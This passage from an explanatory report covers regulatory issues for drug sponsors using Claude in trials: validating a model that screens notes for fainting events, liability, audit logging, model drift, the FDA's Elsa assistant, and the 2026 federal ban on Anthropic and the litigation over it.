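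The sponsor first defines the question, which here is whether people faint more often on BP-17 than on placebo. Next, it defines the context of use, meaning exactly what Claude does and what other evidence there is. Third, it assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Claude has little influence if a doctor also reads every note. But if nobody reads the notes that Claude passes over, any faint recorded in them will probably go unnoticed, and the drug could reach the market without a warning it needs.

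The sponsor then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, and reports the results and any departures from the plan. In the seventh step, the sponsor decides whether the model is good enough for this use. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce safeguards or change the method. For BP-17, the simplest safeguard would be to have a doctor read a random sample of the notes that Claude passed over.

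The testing may need more data than the trial can provide. To show with 95% confidence that Claude misses fewer than 1% of faints, the sponsor needs about 300 notes that describe a real one, and Claude has to find them all:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that missed exactly 1% would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score. If Claude missed one faint, the sponsor would need about 475 such notes to reach the same conclusion. BP-17's trial has 200 participants and might produce ten faints, so the test notes would have to come from other trials. A sponsor should raise this with the FDA before the trial starts. The agency encourages such early contact, according to GMP Compliance's *New FDA-Guidance for Industry draft on AI* (2025).

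### Who answers for an error

Subscribing to Claude does not transfer any of a sponsor's regulatory duties. Under US trial regulations, a sponsor can transfer duties to a contract research organisation only in writing, and the sponsor keeps any duty that the agreement leaves out. The FDA can act against the contractor over the duties it accepted. Under E6(R3), the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for work that it hands to others.

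ArentFox Schiff's *Model Behavior* interprets the joint principles as applying to software vendors as well as sponsors. But the principles aren't binding, so they give the FDA no new power over Anthropic. A sponsor might recover some money from a vendor if their contract allows it, but the sponsor would still have to answer the regulator's questions. If Enveda's reviewers had missed the unit-conversion error in their investigator's brochure, Enveda would have been responsible for it.

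Individuals are accountable too. A representative of the sponsor signs the IND form, which carries a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime. An invented reference that was overlooked rather than wilfully included can still lead to months of questions or, if it bears on safety, a clinical hold.

### What to log

Under Part 11, companies need a secure, time-stamped audit trail that shows who created, changed or deleted a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the person's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature belongs to one person, so Claude can't sign these records.

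These rules apply to records that the FDA requires and to those that companies submit electronically. A chat in which a writer tries three openings for a paragraph usually isn't one. The fainting analysis is, or comes close enough that the sponsor should treat it as one. It should keep:

- the notes Claude read, and its answer for each
- the exact model version, instructions, skill files and settings
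- every correction, with the name of the person who made it and the reason
- the test results that justified using the model

US sponsors must generally keep trial records for two years after the drug's approval, which may be many years after the analysis. They can't count on a vendor to store a conversation that long, so Anthropic's logs don't replace the sponsor's own records. The code and message histories in Claude Science are a good start, as long as the sponsor exports them and controls who can alter them.

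### Why a model that keeps changing is hard to validate

To validate software, a company documents tests showing that it reliably does its job. That is fairly easy with a conventional program, which gives the same output for the same input and changes only when someone installs a new version. Claude can give different answers to the same question, and Anthropic decides when to release new models and retire old ones. A Phase 3 trial can last four years, while Anthropic's newest models went from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 and Opus 5 between January and August 2026.

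Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* lists opacity and performance drift among the problems that the FDA's draft tries to address. The sponsor can't inspect Claude's training data or predict from Anthropic's release notes how a new version will handle its doctors' abbreviations, so it can only find out by testing Claude again.

Even an improved version can make a trial's results misleading. Suppose the old version finds 80% of faints and the new one finds 95%. If the sponsor switches halfway through the trial, the reported rate will jump by about a fifth, though patients are fainting no more often. The comparison with placebo may still be fair, since the switch affects both groups, but a safety committee could easily think that the drug becomes more dangerous over time. To avoid this, the sponsor would have to run the new version on all the old notes.

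The model is only one part of the system. A colleague might edit a skill, or a connector's developer might change its code. Anthropic's biology filters can also pass a question to a weaker model than the one the sponsor tested, so the log should record which model answered each request.

A company that uses Claude through the API can choose a specific version and rerun a fixed set of test notes after every change. This works well for a week-long analysis at the end of a trial. It is much harder for monitoring that runs for years, because the sponsor will probably have to replace the model at least once.

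### Elsa, the FDA's review assistant

The FDA has itself had to deal with a change of model. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, an AI assistant for all staff, from scientific reviewers to inspectors. Elsa ran on Claude in a secure government cloud, and the consulting firm Deloitte developed it under contract, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule*.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that a task that once took two to three days now took six minutes. This is one person's anecdote, and Makary didn't say what the task was or whether the six minutes included checking the answer.

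Other staff were less impressed. A senior official told RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, that Elsa had public data only through April 2024. Reviewers would have had to supply the text of the FDA's draft guidance on AI, which came out nine months later, for Elsa to use it. The FDA Group summarises reports that staff got wrong or incomplete answers about approved products during internal testing. Some reviewers later said that Elsa had invented studies.

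Both accounts can be true, because a model may summarise a 200-page protocol in minutes and still be unreliable at recalling facts. The FDA has published no figures on Elsa's error rate or its effect on review times, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether it saves time overall.

### The order to stop using Claude

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military use of Claude. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic wanted safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might endanger national security.

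The dispute had nothing to do with drug review, but it affected the FDA because the agency belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department had given Claude to its whole workforce only in December, and it shut off access in early March. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). The FDA also began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini.

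On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's designation. By 6 April, the government had told agencies to stop enforcing them and had restored access to Claude, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now* (2026). Elsa apparently stayed on Gemini. This was lawful because the judge left agencies free to choose their suppliers.

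In May the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and announced that it had combined more than 40 data sources and systems into a platform called HALO. Staff had to find and enter information by hand in earlier versions, but Elsa 4.0 can query the agency's data directly. This may matter more to sponsors than the change of model, because Elsa can now draw on far more of what they have submitted.

### What the switch meant for sponsors

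The president's order applied to federal agencies. It didn't stop drug companies from using Claude to prepare submissions, and the FDA never announced that it would reject documents written with Claude. Bristol Myers Squibb announced its deployment of Claude in May, while the court case was still pending.

The switch could still have affected sponsors through the FDA's reviews. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) says reviewers use Elsa to analyse submissions, find gaps in the data and set priorities. In a follow-up, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026), the two lawyers describe the change as rapid, with little transparency. They warn that reviews could become inconsistent and that moving systems quickly could put sponsors' confidential data at risk.

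The FDA says its staff verify all of Elsa's output. This protects well against false statements, because a reviewer who opens the study report will see if Elsa misread it, but it protects much less against omissions. If Claude would have flagged a missing rat study and Gemini doesn't, the reviewer has no output about it to verify. Two similar applications could then get different questions depending on when they arrived.

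The warning about inconsistency is plausible, but nobody has published an example of a review that went differently because of the switch. Human reviewers also differ from one another, so the switch may have added little to the variation sponsors already face. There is also no public evidence that data leaked during the switch, though a sponsor would have trouble detecting a leak.

Sponsors can do little about any of this except make their documents hard to misread, with clear headings and a source for each number. If a question from the FDA seems to rest on a misreading, the sponsor can cite the exact page in its reply. Using Claude, or now Gemini, to predict the questions Elsa will generate would be a mistake, since the FDA's instructions and data differ from the sponsor's even when the underlying model is the same.

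### Where the federal ban stands

Judge Lin ruled in a final decision on 27 August that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for its speech, and that the government had denied the company proper notice. She ruled for the government on some claims, including those against agencies that had taken no lasting action. Her decision was still in effect on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

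Agencies have since been buying Claude again. In October, the health department announced plans to give Anthropic a contract without competition so that its staff could keep using Claude, as FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports. A week later, the government's central purchasing agency agreed with Anthropic on a 40% discount on usage for federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The governmentwide ban no longer operates in practice, and FDA staff may again have Claude as a general assistant, even though Elsa uses Gemini.

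The Pentagon's restrictions are a separate matter. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin struck down only one designation. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

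Most sponsors can ignore this, but some drug companies also work for the military, for example on vaccines. Hegseth initially tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin struck that down as well, and the government conceded in her court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026). But that case concerned the other designation, so a company with a Pentagon contract should get legal advice before it uses Claude for Pentagon work.
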